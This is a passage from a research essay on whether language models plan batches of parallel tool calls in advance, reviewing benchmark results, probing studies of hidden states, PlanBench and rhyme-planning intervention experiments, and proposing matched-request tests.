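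These results don't establish that the model can batch calls but can't track dependencies, because NESTFUL also has longer sequences and an unfamiliar notation. Basu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, none of the open models they tested had been trained on its labels. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes small models that had a full match on 0.0% and 0.1% of requests and rarely passed results by reference. Their training had covered references to identifiers and addresses but not to computed values. A model might correctly put the subtraction last and still lose the point for writing the reference wrongly.

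The breakdown by type of dependency is more informative, though it covers only the 2024 models. The best four won about 75% of the time when a request had a single dependency, and much less often when it had two or more. They handled a chain in which A feeds B, but did significantly worse when A and B both fed C, as in the request to book a flight to the warmer of Paris and Tokyo.

When a system can retry, its final list of calls doesn't show whether it relied on feedback from earlier failures. *Harness Engineering* introduces HEART, in which copies of Qwen3-8B plan, make calls, check the results and plan again after a failure. With one worked example, HEART had a full match on 44% of requests when allowed up to three rounds of replanning and 15% when allowed none. Most of its correct sequences therefore depended on that feedback.

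### Calls that go out too early

If a model doesn't wait for a tool's result, it has to fill in the argument that depends on it, and sometimes it can work out the value itself. In one of Patel and colleagues' tests, the model had to find the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. It wrote a short program containing both tool calls. Between them, it calculated the circumference itself as $2\pi \times 7 \approx 43.98$ and passed that number to the second tool, ignoring the first tool's result.

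The second call was both correct and premature. The team had designed the program format so that the model would supply intermediate values from its own knowledge. Thirteen of the 14 models got between 73% and 96% of these chains right. The fourteenth, GPT-4.1, mostly failed because of a problem with line breaks in its code.

Even in the ordinary format, a model gained nothing by waiting for information, because the test's stand-in tools only returned the arguments they had received. A model that waited for the circumference would get back the number 7 and still have to calculate the circumference itself.

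A model can harmlessly calculate a circumference itself, but it can't calculate today's temperature in Paris. If it booked the flight in its first turn, it would be guessing the destination, with roughly an even chance of being right. A request that tests whether a model waits for a result should therefore depend on a value the model can neither know nor derive.

Neither benchmark measures how often this kind of error occurs. BFCL's parallel requests contain no dependencies to violate. NESTFUL's full-match score counts a guessed number as a failure, but does the same for a wrong tool, a missing call or a mistyped label. The gap between NESTFUL's two scores, which is 26 points for GPT-5.4, gives a rough idea of how many of these failures could be guessed numbers. Basu and colleagues attribute such gaps to models reaching the right answer by a different route, and one example would be a model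 that worked out the intermediate result without calling a tool. They also found that when models worked one step at a time, the best ones occasionally used their own knowledge in place of a tool. The gap doesn't include wrong guesses, because they fail on both scores.

### What raises and lowers batching

How readily a model batches its calls depends on the prompt as well as on the dependencies in the request. Anthropic tells developers they can make parallel calls more likely by adding a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to "invoke all relevant tools simultaneously rather than sequentially" whenever it needs several independent operations. Anthropic also supplies a stronger version for when that isn't enough.

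The layout of earlier messages can also affect whether a model makes parallel calls. After a batch, the developer's software should return all the results in one user message, with no text before them. Anthropic lists returning each result in a separate message among the reasons a model may stop making parallel calls. Separate messages don't change the dependencies in the next request, but they make the conversation so far look like a series of single calls, and the model may continue that pattern.

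Taheri and colleagues measured how much the format of the calls matters by testing small models in up to three formats. In native function calling, the model uses the special markers it learned in training. In prompt-based calling, a system prompt lists the tools and the model writes its calls as an ordinary reply. In their own format, the model also writes an ordinary reply, but the prompt says that it will need "one or more" calls and asks for a list with one entry per call.

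Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, had an accuracy on parallel requests of 0.0% in the native format, 16.0% with the standard prompt and 78.5% with the new one. On simple requests, its accuracy was 38.0%, 67.9% and 62.7%. The new prompt was therefore slightly worse than the standard one for single calls but far better for batches. Qwen3-4B scored about 92% on parallel requests in all three formats. The new format changes several things at once, and the team refined it through repeated testing on BFCL, so the gain may not be as large on other requests. Still, Phi-4 Mini evidently had most of the ability it needed for these batches but didn't show it in the usual formats.

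Training can also leave a model much better at simple requests than at parallel ones. After Popescu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-4B on a public set of tool-calling examples, it got 94.3% of simple requests right but only 2.5% of parallel ones. The version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 93.0% and 87.5%. The examples can't fully explain the low parallel score, since a model with a looped design reached 83.0% on parallel requests after training on the same set. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, similarly mentions a "parallel-call collapse" in the previous version, which was fixed in the new 70-billion-parameter model.

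Although o4-mini got 84.5% of "multiple" requests right, it scored exactly zero in every parallel category. A model that capable should get at least a few parallel requests right by luck, so the zeros look more like the result of a restriction on the number of calls than a lack of skill. An example from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, shows that such a restriction can override the user's instructions. With parallel calls switched off, GPT-4.1 mini made only one call even though the user had explicitly told it to call the tool twice.

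### Why cues don't settle the question

All this fits the template account well. If a sentence in the system prompt or a change in message layout can make a model batch its calls more or less often, batching is plausibly a habit that surface features trigger.

But a model that plans would also respond to wording, because much of what it knows about dependencies comes from how the request is phrased. "Then" often signals a dependency, while "and" often doesn't. A human assistant would respond to those words too. Anthropic's recommended sentence asks for simultaneous calls only when the operations are independent, so to follow it properly, the model has to work out which ones are.

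Cues can also affect how a model carries out a plan it already has. A model could represent both lookups from the start but make only one call because the conversation so far suggests that calls are made one at a time. The effect of message layout is harder to reconcile with planning than the effect of the prompt, since layout has no bearing on which calls depend on which. Even so, it could reflect a reasonable inference about how the runtime works.

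If a cue made the model batch dependent calls, that would be stronger evidence against planning. If Anthropic's sentence increased batching of independent calls but not dependent ones, the model would be distinguishing between the two. If both increased equally, the sentence would only have made the model more likely to batch. Neither BFCL's parallel categories nor NESTFUL can show the difference, because the comparison requires both kinds of request in the same format.

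### Matched requests

A better test would use pairs of requests that differ only in whether one call depends on another. One pair could be "Check the weather in Paris and Tokyo" and the earlier variant that asks about Tokyo only if it's raining in Paris. But a model could learn to delay the second call whenever a request contains "if", so the test also needs independent requests with that word ("If it's no trouble, check the weather in Paris and Tokyo") and dependent requests without it ("Find out which city Ana lives in and check the weather there").

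Changing `get_weather` to an arbitrary name while keeping its description shows whether the model relies on a familiar name. Reversing the tool list shows whether the model tends to call tools in the order they are listed. Neither change affects which calls can run in parallel, so a model that tracks dependencies should still batch the same calls.

The most demanding version uses tools that the model can't have met in training. Suppose the user writes "Use tamber and ollick on the parcel marked 4471", and the developer has defined the tools like this:

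```
tamber   takes: the mark on a parcel   returns: a crate number
ollick   takes: the mark on a parcel   returns: a weight
```

Both calls can go out at once, each with 4471 as its argument. If one line changes so that `ollick` takes a crate number instead, the model has to call `tamber` first and wait for the result, even though the request is word for word the same. If it doesn't wait, the mistake is easy to spot, because it will have passed `ollick` a parcel mark or an invented crate number.

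A model that handled both versions correctly couldn't be relying on a template for those tools or that phrasing. It might still have learned a general rule that a call must wait if its input is another tool's output. A defender of the template account could call that rule a template too, but since it is a rule for finding dependencies, the two sides would then mostly agree.

However, success wouldn't show when the model found the dependency. It might have worked out the whole batch before writing anything, or it might have written the `tamber` call first and only then noticed that it had no crate number. The calls alone can separate the one-at-a-time and advance-plan accounts only if the first call contains information about the later ones. To do this, we could give every tool a required argument for the total number of calls in the turn. If the model wrote 2 in the first call when the tools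 were independent and 1 when they weren't, it must have worked out the size of the batch before writing the rest. But the argument might create the plan it is supposed to detect, because a model that normally goes one call at a time would have to count ahead to fill it in and could then use the number as a guide.

### Scoring a model on both kinds of request

Suppose researchers run 100 independent requests and 100 matched dependent ones. On an independent request, the right first turn contains both calls. On a dependent request, it contains only the first. We can then define two rates:

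$$H = \frac{\text{independent requests batched}}{100} \qquad F = \frac{\text{dependent requests batched}}{100}$$

$H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-batching rate. A model that always batches gets every independent request right and every dependent one wrong, so $H = 1$ and $F = 1$. A model that tracks dependencies imperfectly might batch 90 of the independent requests and 10 of the dependent ones. The invented results below also include a model that never batches and one that batches unless the request contains "if", assuming half the requests of each kind contain the word.

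| Model | Independent requests right | Dependent requests right | $H$ | $F$ | $H - F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always batches | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Never batches | 0% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Holds back at "if" | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Tracks dependencies | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

On a benchmark with only independent requests, the model that always batches would score 100% and the one that tracks dependencies would score 90%. The third row shows why the requests need careful wording. If every dependent request contained "if" and no independent request did, the model that reacts to that word would get a perfect result, with $H = 1$ and $F = 0$.

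$H - F$ also helps interpret the effects of prompts. Suppose a batching instruction raises $H$ from 0.60 to 0.90 and $F$ from 0.10 to 0.40. The model now makes many more correct batches, but $H - F$ is still 0.50, so it batches more readily without being any better at distinguishing when it should. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports a comparable shift in whether models call tools at all. Training on examples that contrasted a call with a stock refusal made a small model call tools on almost every request. Its accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points on two kinds of request that needed calls, but fell by 41 points on requests where no tool was relevant.

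With matched pairs, researchers can also count how often a model gets both members right. The model that always batches would get 0 pairs out of 100, and one that batched at random half the time would average 25. The model that tracks dependencies would get 80 to 90, depending on whether its mistakes fell in the same pairs. A hundred requests of each kind is enough to tell these three models apart but not to rank similar models, since a true rate from about 83% to 94% could plausibly produce a score of 90%.

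### The precedent in PlanBench

Planning researchers have already had a similar argument. In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced PlanBench, a set of tests for planning. One of them uses Blocksworld, a classic problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. The model can pick up, put down, stack or unstack one block at a time, and must write a sequence of these actions that reaches a given arrangement. Software checks whether the plan is valid, so any correct sequence passes.

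PlanBench also includes Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with the names disguised. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The preconditions and effects are otherwise identical. A classical planner such as Graphplan would do equally well on both versions, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

Kambhampati argues that language models succeed at planning problems through a kind of approximate retrieval. Their training data includes many plans and general advice about how to do things, which a model can recombine into something that looks right. Producing a plan that works is harder, because one action can undo what another needs. He also points out that a standard language model spends about the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is, whereas a search generally takes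 more computation on harder problems. Changing the names in a problem should make a model perform much worse if it is retrieving, but should matter little if it is really planning.

For the models of the time, it was. In tests that Kambhampati's group published in 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and fewer than 5% of the disguised ones.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, have done better than earlier models. In 2024 Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When they replaced the names with random strings, it solved 37.3%. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp gave newer models harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong classical planner. Disguising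 the names still lowered every language model's score, but by less than researchers had found with earlier models. Current models are several generations newer than GPT-5.

These results are hard to explain by simple retrieval. Few documents can contain plans in which objects crave and attack one another, except those about PlanBench itself, and the random strings avoid that problem. Kambhampati and his colleagues accepted that o1 was a different kind of system from earlier language models, but stressed that it solved under a quarter of a set of longer problems and often produced plans for problems that had no solution. They have since argued that training on automatically checked answers gradually builds the checker's verdicts into the model, so that some of what looks like reasoning when the model answers was done earlier, during training. This is much like the case of the stored rocket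 plans and can be given the same reply, that a model can use a learned ability to represent and compare later steps.

Critics of the disguised test object that a drop in performance doesn't prove retrieval, because meaningful names help people too. In the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle, people do far better when the rule is about who may drink alcohol than when it is about letters and numbers, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. They add that misleading names such as "attack" and "feast" make the problem harder for reasons unrelated to planning. The comparison with random strings weakens this second objection, since o1-preview did even worse with random strings than with misleading names. But a model that solves a third of the problems without help from the names is clearly doing something besides matching them to familiar plans.

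The same caution applies to `tamber` and `ollick`. Strange names will probably make a model worse at tool calling in general, so a lower score on the dependent requests alone would prove little. A better test is whether $H - F$ stays well above zero. If $H$ fell from 0.90 to 0.70 and $F$ stayed at 0.10, the model would be batching less but still telling the two kinds of request apart. If $F$ instead rose to 0.70, matching $H$, the model's earlier success must have depended on the familiar names.

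PlanBench is weaker evidence about what happens inside the model, because o1-preview wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering and could have tried and rejected many sequences in that text. A model that goes straight from the request to its first tool call writes no such reasoning, so any planning it does must be latent.

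## What hidden states reveal before the first call

A model that writes no reasoning goes straight from the last token of its prompt to the first token of its first call. By that last token it has processed the tool definitions and the whole request, so if it has worked out a batch of calls in advance, the hidden states there should reflect it. Several teams have trained probes on these states, and most of the probes work well. However, they may only be detecting what the request contains, and most of the batch can be inferred from a request for the weather in Paris and Tokyo.

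### Whether a request needs a tool

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a task needs a tool. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has easy, medium and hard tasks. An easy task might be doing a small sum or naming the capital of France, and a hard one might be doing a multiplication in the trillions or giving the date of an invented event. They first had each model answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool only if the model failed. Then they ran the model on each prompt, collected the hidden states at the last token from every layer, and trained a linear probe on 900 tasks. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden states by a weight and adds up the results.

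On 2,250 further tasks, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six Qwen and Llama models. The initials stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, give a simpler reading, which for this task comes to

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{needed}} > s_{\text{not needed}})$$

AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score $s$ to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen task that doesn't. Suppose a probe gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three tasks that need a tool, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two that don't. It orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Unlike plain accuracy, AUROC doesn't go up when one kind of task is much more common than the other.

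It is less clear what these probes detect. The label records whether the model fails without a tool, so any good measure of difficulty would predict it, and difficulty is often visible in the task's wording, such as long numbers or unfamiliar names. Among medium tasks alone, the probes still had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91, so they do more than separate the three difficulty levels. Sun and colleagues also trained a second probe to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, then used each probe to decide when Qwen3-4B should call a tool. At about 0.46 calls per task, the model got 84.8% of answers right with the original probe and 82.2% with the difficulty probe. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues.

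Needing a tool is also different from being about to call one. With no instruction for or against calling tools, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the 750 easy tasks, although models can solve most of those unaided. On Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues used the model's probability of opening with a tool call to decide when to allow one. At about 0.76 calls per task, this gave 85.6% accuracy, against 90.4% with the probe. They conclude that models know when they need tools but fail to act on it. That may be right, but a signal that doesn't guide the model's next action can hardly be a plan for that action.

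In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) found the same gap using recordings of agents at work. Their probe predicted whether the next recorded step was a tool call with 75.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Always answering "tool" would have scored about 51%. The features that contributed most had labels such as numerical data, measurements and formal language, which seem to describe the content of a request more than a decision about it. When GPT-OSS 20B worked through held-out recordings itself, it skipped the tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. This is useful for monitoring an agent, but the probe again predicted what the model should do better than what it actually did.

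### Which tool the request calls for

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to identify the particular tool from a model's hidden states. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over two or three example requests to get a "tool vector". They then assigned each new request to the tool whose vector was closest in direction to the request's own hidden state. On an easy list of 15 tools, this method picked the right tool for 94% to 98% of requests in the three models they studied most closely.

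The method even worked on models that were bad at calling tools. The base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has had no training in following instructions, wrote the correct tool name for 3% of BFCL requests, while its hidden states pointed to the correct tool for 75%. To check whether the model had chosen the right tool but couldn't express the choice, Wu and colleagues repeated the exercise without a language model. They used BGE-small, a small text encoder, which turns a passage into a vector according to its meaning. It received the request but no tool list, and it found the right tool for 81% of requests, compared with between 53% and 82% for the language models' hidden states.

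A request-only control gives the probe's task to a predictor that receives the request but none of the language model's hidden states. The predictor here is BGE-small, which cannot call tools and has no batch to plan. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the language model has chosen anything.

The results were much the same on MetaTool, a benchmark in which the model chooses among ten similar tools. A readout of the hidden states identified the correct tool for 72% of requests with Gemma 3 4B, 43% with Qwen 3 4B and 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 75% for the encoder. Qwen answered correctly 71% of the time, so the readout missed many choices that the model went on to make. A failed readout is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

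The correct tool is a poor target for this purpose, because the meaning of the request and the model's choice usually indicate the same tool. They differ when the model makes a mistake. For each model, the table shows how many of its wrong choices on MetaTool each of three predictors matched.

| Model | Wrong choices | Named by its hidden states | Named by the request-only encoder | Named by the closest tool description |
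|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 274 | 156 | 73 | 106 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 227 | 104 | 67 | 97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 282 | 62 | 67 | 104 |

Gemma's hidden states predicted its mistakes far better than the text did. Llama's hidden states predicted its mistakes only slightly better than the closest tool description did. Gemma's hidden states predicted 94 of Llama's mistakes, nearly as many as Llama's own hidden states did. Qwen's hidden states predicted its mistakes less well than the tool descriptions did.

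Wu and colleagues also gave each model every MetaTool request twice, with the same ten tools in a different order each time, and kept the requests where the model's answer changed. A predictor that has only the request and the set of tools must make the same prediction for both runs, so overall its predictions will match the answer from the same run exactly as often as the answer from the other run. If a predictor matches the same run's answer more often, it must be using other information. The counts at the last layer were as follows.

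| Model | Runs | Named this run's answer | Named the other run's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 328 | 172 | 75 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 326 | 76 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 252 | 92 | 80 |

Only Gemma passed the test the team had fixed in advance. At a middle layer, Gemma still favoured its own answer, by 148 to 94, but failed a further check meant to rule out the effect of a tool's position in the list. Neither of the other models passed at that layer. Qwen did pass at a middle layer when the team moved the reading point to just after the opening of the answer, but they tried this only after seeing the first results.

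In one of the three models, the hidden states before the answer contain information about the model's own choice that isn't available from the request and the set of tools. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this information reflects a decision or just the model's interpretation of that particular list. The model also converts the last layer directly into scores for the next token, so a readout there may detect a tool name that is about to appear rather than a plan.

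Another of their results shows that a simple property of the test data can look like a signal from the model. When a request was about equally close to two tool vectors, the model's call was more likely to be wrong, and on BFCL the difference in closeness ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. But nearly all the errors occurred on tool lists where at least two tools had example requests. Checking only whether a list met that condition, without using the model, gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the difference in closeness gave an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.63.

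### How far ahead the readouts reach

A batch of tool calls is longer than one tool name, so a plan for it would have to cover text further ahead. Dong and colleagues used probes to predict attributes of a response before it began. Two of these attributes are similar to the size of a batch: the number of tokens in the response and the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values in four instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and more weakly in the base versions. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another, though less accurately.

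Someone who read only the prompts could make similar predictions. A maths problem with six quantities usually takes more steps than one with two. Dong and colleagues argue that their probes pick up more than simple correlations, because the signal builds up through the layers instead of being present from the start. However, a model also needs several layers to work out what a request is asking for, so a representation of the request would build up in the same way. Comparing the probe with a text encoder that reads only the problem would show how much the hidden states add to what the text already predicts.

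Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a shortcut of just this kind. They followed the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks, having trained the smaller model on those tasks. At each token they used the hidden state to predict the next few tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. Early hidden states predicted the length poorly on most tasks. Two tasks seemed to be exceptions: parity (whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list) and finding the largest sum in a list of numbers. On both, the model works through the list item by item, so the length of the reasoning depends on the length of the list, which is in the prompt. The early predictions were unreliable on a third task, deciding whether two points in a network were connected, where the length of the reasoning depends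 on the path between the points.

The parity task also shows how late an answer can appear in the hidden states. The whole list is in the prompt, so the answer is fixed before the model writes anything. After the model had counted the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.51, where chance is 0.5. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97 in the specially trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. On general-knowledge questions the answer appeared much earlier, but guesses based on this early signal were less accurate than the model's own answers without reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a plan.

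The probes' predictions of upcoming tokens also lost accuracy quickly. In the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then fell. It stayed high for longer only on tasks such as parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern. The text of a batch of tool calls is at least as regular, so a probe might correctly predict tokens deep inside the second call because it had learned where the brackets and argument names go. Only its predictions of tool names and argument values would be informative.

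Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *PARASCOPES*, tried to reconstruct a whole paragraph from the hidden states at the line break before it. One method was to copy those states into the same model with an empty prompt and let it write. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the result was about as close to the real paragraph as what the model wrote when given the paragraph's first five tokens. When they tried to reconstruct an outline of the entire response from its beginning, they recovered the general subject but few details.

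They also had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on assigned topics and measured when the second topic became readable. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, text reconstructed from tokens just before the line break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the line break and 0.65 just after it. If tool calls work like this, "Tokyo" would become readable only once the Paris call had closed, as the one-at-a-time account predicts. But the model could still have had a plan before the break, stored in the hidden states over the request while those at the current position encoded the current sentence. Dong and colleagues saw a similar dip when they predicted which animal would appear in a story. Their accuracy was high at the start, lower in the middle and high again just before the animal's name.

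The experiment closest to an agent's work is by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes, choosing one move per turn, and trained a decoder to predict its next ten moves from the hidden states before the first move. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using hidden states from after the model's reasoning, and 41.5% of the time using those from before it. The states from before the reasoning were better for predicting longer sequences, with a best result of 7.3% for five correct moves in a row. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representation from the broader layout toward the next move.

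With four possible moves, the chance of guessing five in a row is

$$0.25^5 \approx 0.1\%$$

so 7.3% is far above chance. It is also more than the 1.2% one would expect if the decoder got each move right 41.5% of the time independently. However, routes through a maze contain straight stretches. If one route in five began with five identical moves, a person who picked a direction at random and repeated it would be right 5% of the time without knowing anything about the maze. The team also showed that a probe could recover a rough map from the same hidden states, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The decoder may have used the map to work out part of the route itself. Against this, they point out that their largest decoder did no better than a smaller one, which would be odd if the decoder were doing the navigating. A tougher comparison would give a decoder the maze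 and no hidden states. It would be the request-only control for a maze.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A hidden state can help with later tokens without the model having prepared for them. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and the result also happens to be useful later.

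To write the Paris call, the model needs to represent that the user wants the weather in a list of cities. This representation also helps with the Tokyo call, so it would be a breadcrumb. If the model also stored "then Tokyo, then stop" while writing "Paris", it would be pre-caching. A probe for the second call could succeed in either case.

The two can be told apart by changing how a model learns. In ordinary training, an error on one token adjusts the computation at that position and at every earlier position it drew on. If $\ell_i$ is the error on the token predicted at position $i$, the computation at $i$ therefore changes so as to reduce

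$$\ell_i + \ell_{i+1} + \ell_{i+2} + \dots$$

The 2024 paper compares this with "myopic" training, which blocks the later terms and leaves only $\ell_i$. A model trained this way can still leave breadcrumbs, but its training does not favour pre-caching. The difference in performance between the two models, which the paper calls the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching contributes.

On an artificial task that a model can solve only by pre-caching, myopic training reduced pre-caching, as expected. On ordinary text, a small GPT-2-style model did about as well with myopic training as without it, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. According to *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary of the work, myopic training harmed performance on integer multiplication, and in the Pythia family the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size.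 Hanna and Ameisen later found that latent planning, by their stricter definition, also grows with scale. Today's agents run on far larger models than any of these, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to them.

The task matters as well as the model's size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's computation over its prompt into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared with later tokens. The codes were mostly informative about the next few tokens when the model generated strings from an artificial grammar, but they stayed informative much further ahead when it looked for a path through a network. The paper also found that models keep information about correct continuations that they don't produce. For the weather request, calling Tokyo before Paris would have worked equally well, so a probe might detect an order of calls that the model never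 writes.

### Counting calls by counting cities

A probe for the number of calls in a batch would have the same problem as the length predictions on parity, because the number of calls usually equals the number of items the user names.

In a hypothetical test of 400 requests, the number of cities equals the number of calls 360 times, so a program that only counts cities scores 90%. A probe that gets 350 of those 360 right, and 18 of the other 40, scores 92%, only two points more than the program. It also fails on more than half of the requests where counting cities gives the wrong answer.

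The table below gives requests that break the link. Each city count appears once with one call and once with two.

| Request | Cities named | Calls in a sensible first turn |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the weather in Paris?" | 1 | 1 |
| "Check the weather and the local time in Paris." | 1 | 2 |
| "My sister lives in Tokyo. What's the weather in Paris?" | 2 | 1 |
| "Check the weather in Paris and Tokyo." | 2 | 2 |

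A good text encoder could predict from a request's meaning whether it needs one call or several. To prevent this, researchers can keep the request the same and change the tool. "Check the weather in Paris and Tokyo" needs two calls if the weather tool accepts one city, and one call if it accepts a list. An encoder that receives only the request must give the same answer for both versions, so it will be right exactly half the time.

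An encoder that also received the tool definitions might do better, but any such control has a limit. The hidden states at the last prompt token depend only on the prompt, so a sufficiently powerful predictor that read the whole prompt could predict the batch as well as any probe. The most informative cases are therefore those where the model does something a sensible reader wouldn't expect.

### A probe for the whole batch

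A good experiment would label each prompt by what the model does rather than what it should do. Researchers would switch off written reasoning, run the model on each prompt and count the calls in its first turn. They would then train a linear probe on the hidden states at the last prompt token and compare it with four other predictors: a count of the items named in the request, a text encoder given the request, a text encoder given the request and the tool definitions, and a probe on the hidden states of a different language model. The comparison with the other model's probe matters most where the two models behave differently. If model A sends both lookups together and model B sends one, and B's hidden states predict A's behaviour as well as A's own do, then the probe is detecting features of the prompt rather than A's choice. The test requests should use tools and phrasings absent from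 the probe's training data, to make sure it hasn't just learned to associate "and" with two calls.

Dependencies need a separate test, because in simple cases they determine the number of calls. With two tools, a dependency means one call in the first turn and independence means two, so a probe for either is a probe for both. A third tool can separate them. Here the invented tools `tamber` and `ollick` both take the mark on a parcel, and the user asks for all three tools to be used on parcel 4471:

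```
tamber   takes: a parcel mark    returns: a crate number
ollick   takes: a parcel mark    returns: a weight

version 1
veskin   takes: a crate number   returns: a delivery date

version 2
veskin   takes: a weight         returns: a delivery date
```

In both versions, the correct first turn calls `tamber` and `ollick` but not `veskin`, which depends on `tamber` in version 1 and on `ollick` in version 2. A probe trained on many such sets of tools, with the names and order shuffled, would predict which of the first two calls supplies the input to the third. If it succeeded on new tools and clearly outperformed the encoder that reads the definitions, the model's hidden states would contain part of the dependency graph before the first call, including a dependency that doesn't affect which calls belong in the first turn.

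Reading the hidden states at the end of the prompt, in the middle of the first call and just after it closes would also help. If the model decides on calls one at a time, a probe for "another call follows" should improve sharply at the end of the first call, just as the second topic became much easier to read at the line break in the experiment by Pochinkov and colleagues. If the model plans its calls in advance, the probe should do well from the end of the prompt, although its accuracy might dip during the first call for the reason given earlier.

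Repeated sampling can partly show, without a probe, whether a model settles the number of calls before writing the first one. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different batches of calls. Say a model receives the same request 100 times and writes exactly the same Paris call every time, but goes on to Tokyo in only 70 of the runs. The text and hidden states are the same in all 100 runs until the end of the Paris call, and the runs first differ at the next token. So the model can't have settled the number of calls before then, and earlier hidden states could encode at most a 70% chance of a second call. If all 100 runs contained both calls, the model might have planned both from the start, or it might reliably choose the second only at the end of the first.

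A search found no studies that train a probe on the number of calls in a batch. The study with the closest materials is by Yeats and colleagues, who recorded hidden states from 18 models on BFCL and trained linear probes to detect faulty calls, mostly with an AUROC above 0.80. But they used only requests that need a single call, and they read the hidden state at the last token of the call, after the model had finished writing it. The same setup could be applied to BFCL's parallel requests by reading the last token of the prompt instead. Many of those requests would first need rewriting so that the number of calls no longer matched the number of things the user named.

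## Interventions that test planning in ordinary text

Even if a probe could predict the number of calls in a batch, the model might not be using that information. Suppose the city-spotting program also stored a count of the cities it had found but never read it again. A probe could recover the count perfectly, but changing it from 2 to 1 would not change the calls. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists several reasons why later options might be readable from a hidden state. The state may encode how things in the environment are related, the model may have worked out the consequences of each option, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the later options by itself.

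To find out whether the model uses a hidden state, researchers change it and let the model carry on writing. Everything else in the prompt stays the same, so a consistent difference in the output must come from the change. If $m(x)$ is some measure of the output for prompt $x$, such as the probability that a line ends in "rabbit", the effect of replacing hidden state $h$ with $h'$ is

$$m(x \mid h \leftarrow h') - m(x)$$

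An intervention can miss a plan that the model holds elsewhere. It can also seem to find a plan that isn't there, because a strong enough intervention can force a word directly into the output. Researchers therefore check which words change and at which positions the intervention works, and they compare its effects with those of random or unrelated changes.

Most of these experiments use rhyming couplets. The second line has to end with a rhyme, and the several words before the rhyme have to lead up to it.

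### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known experiment is by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected to find that the model improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the last word, but it could also have picked the rhyme first and written towards it.

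To trace the computation, the researchers trained a second network that imitates part of the model using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any time. They then worked back from the word "rabbit", drawing a graph of which features had influenced which others. The graph showed that features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

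The second network is only an approximation, so the graph was a hypothesis that the researchers had to test on the real model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed. A separate graph for the word "like" showed that it disappeared because the "rabbit" features had been promoting features for comparisons.

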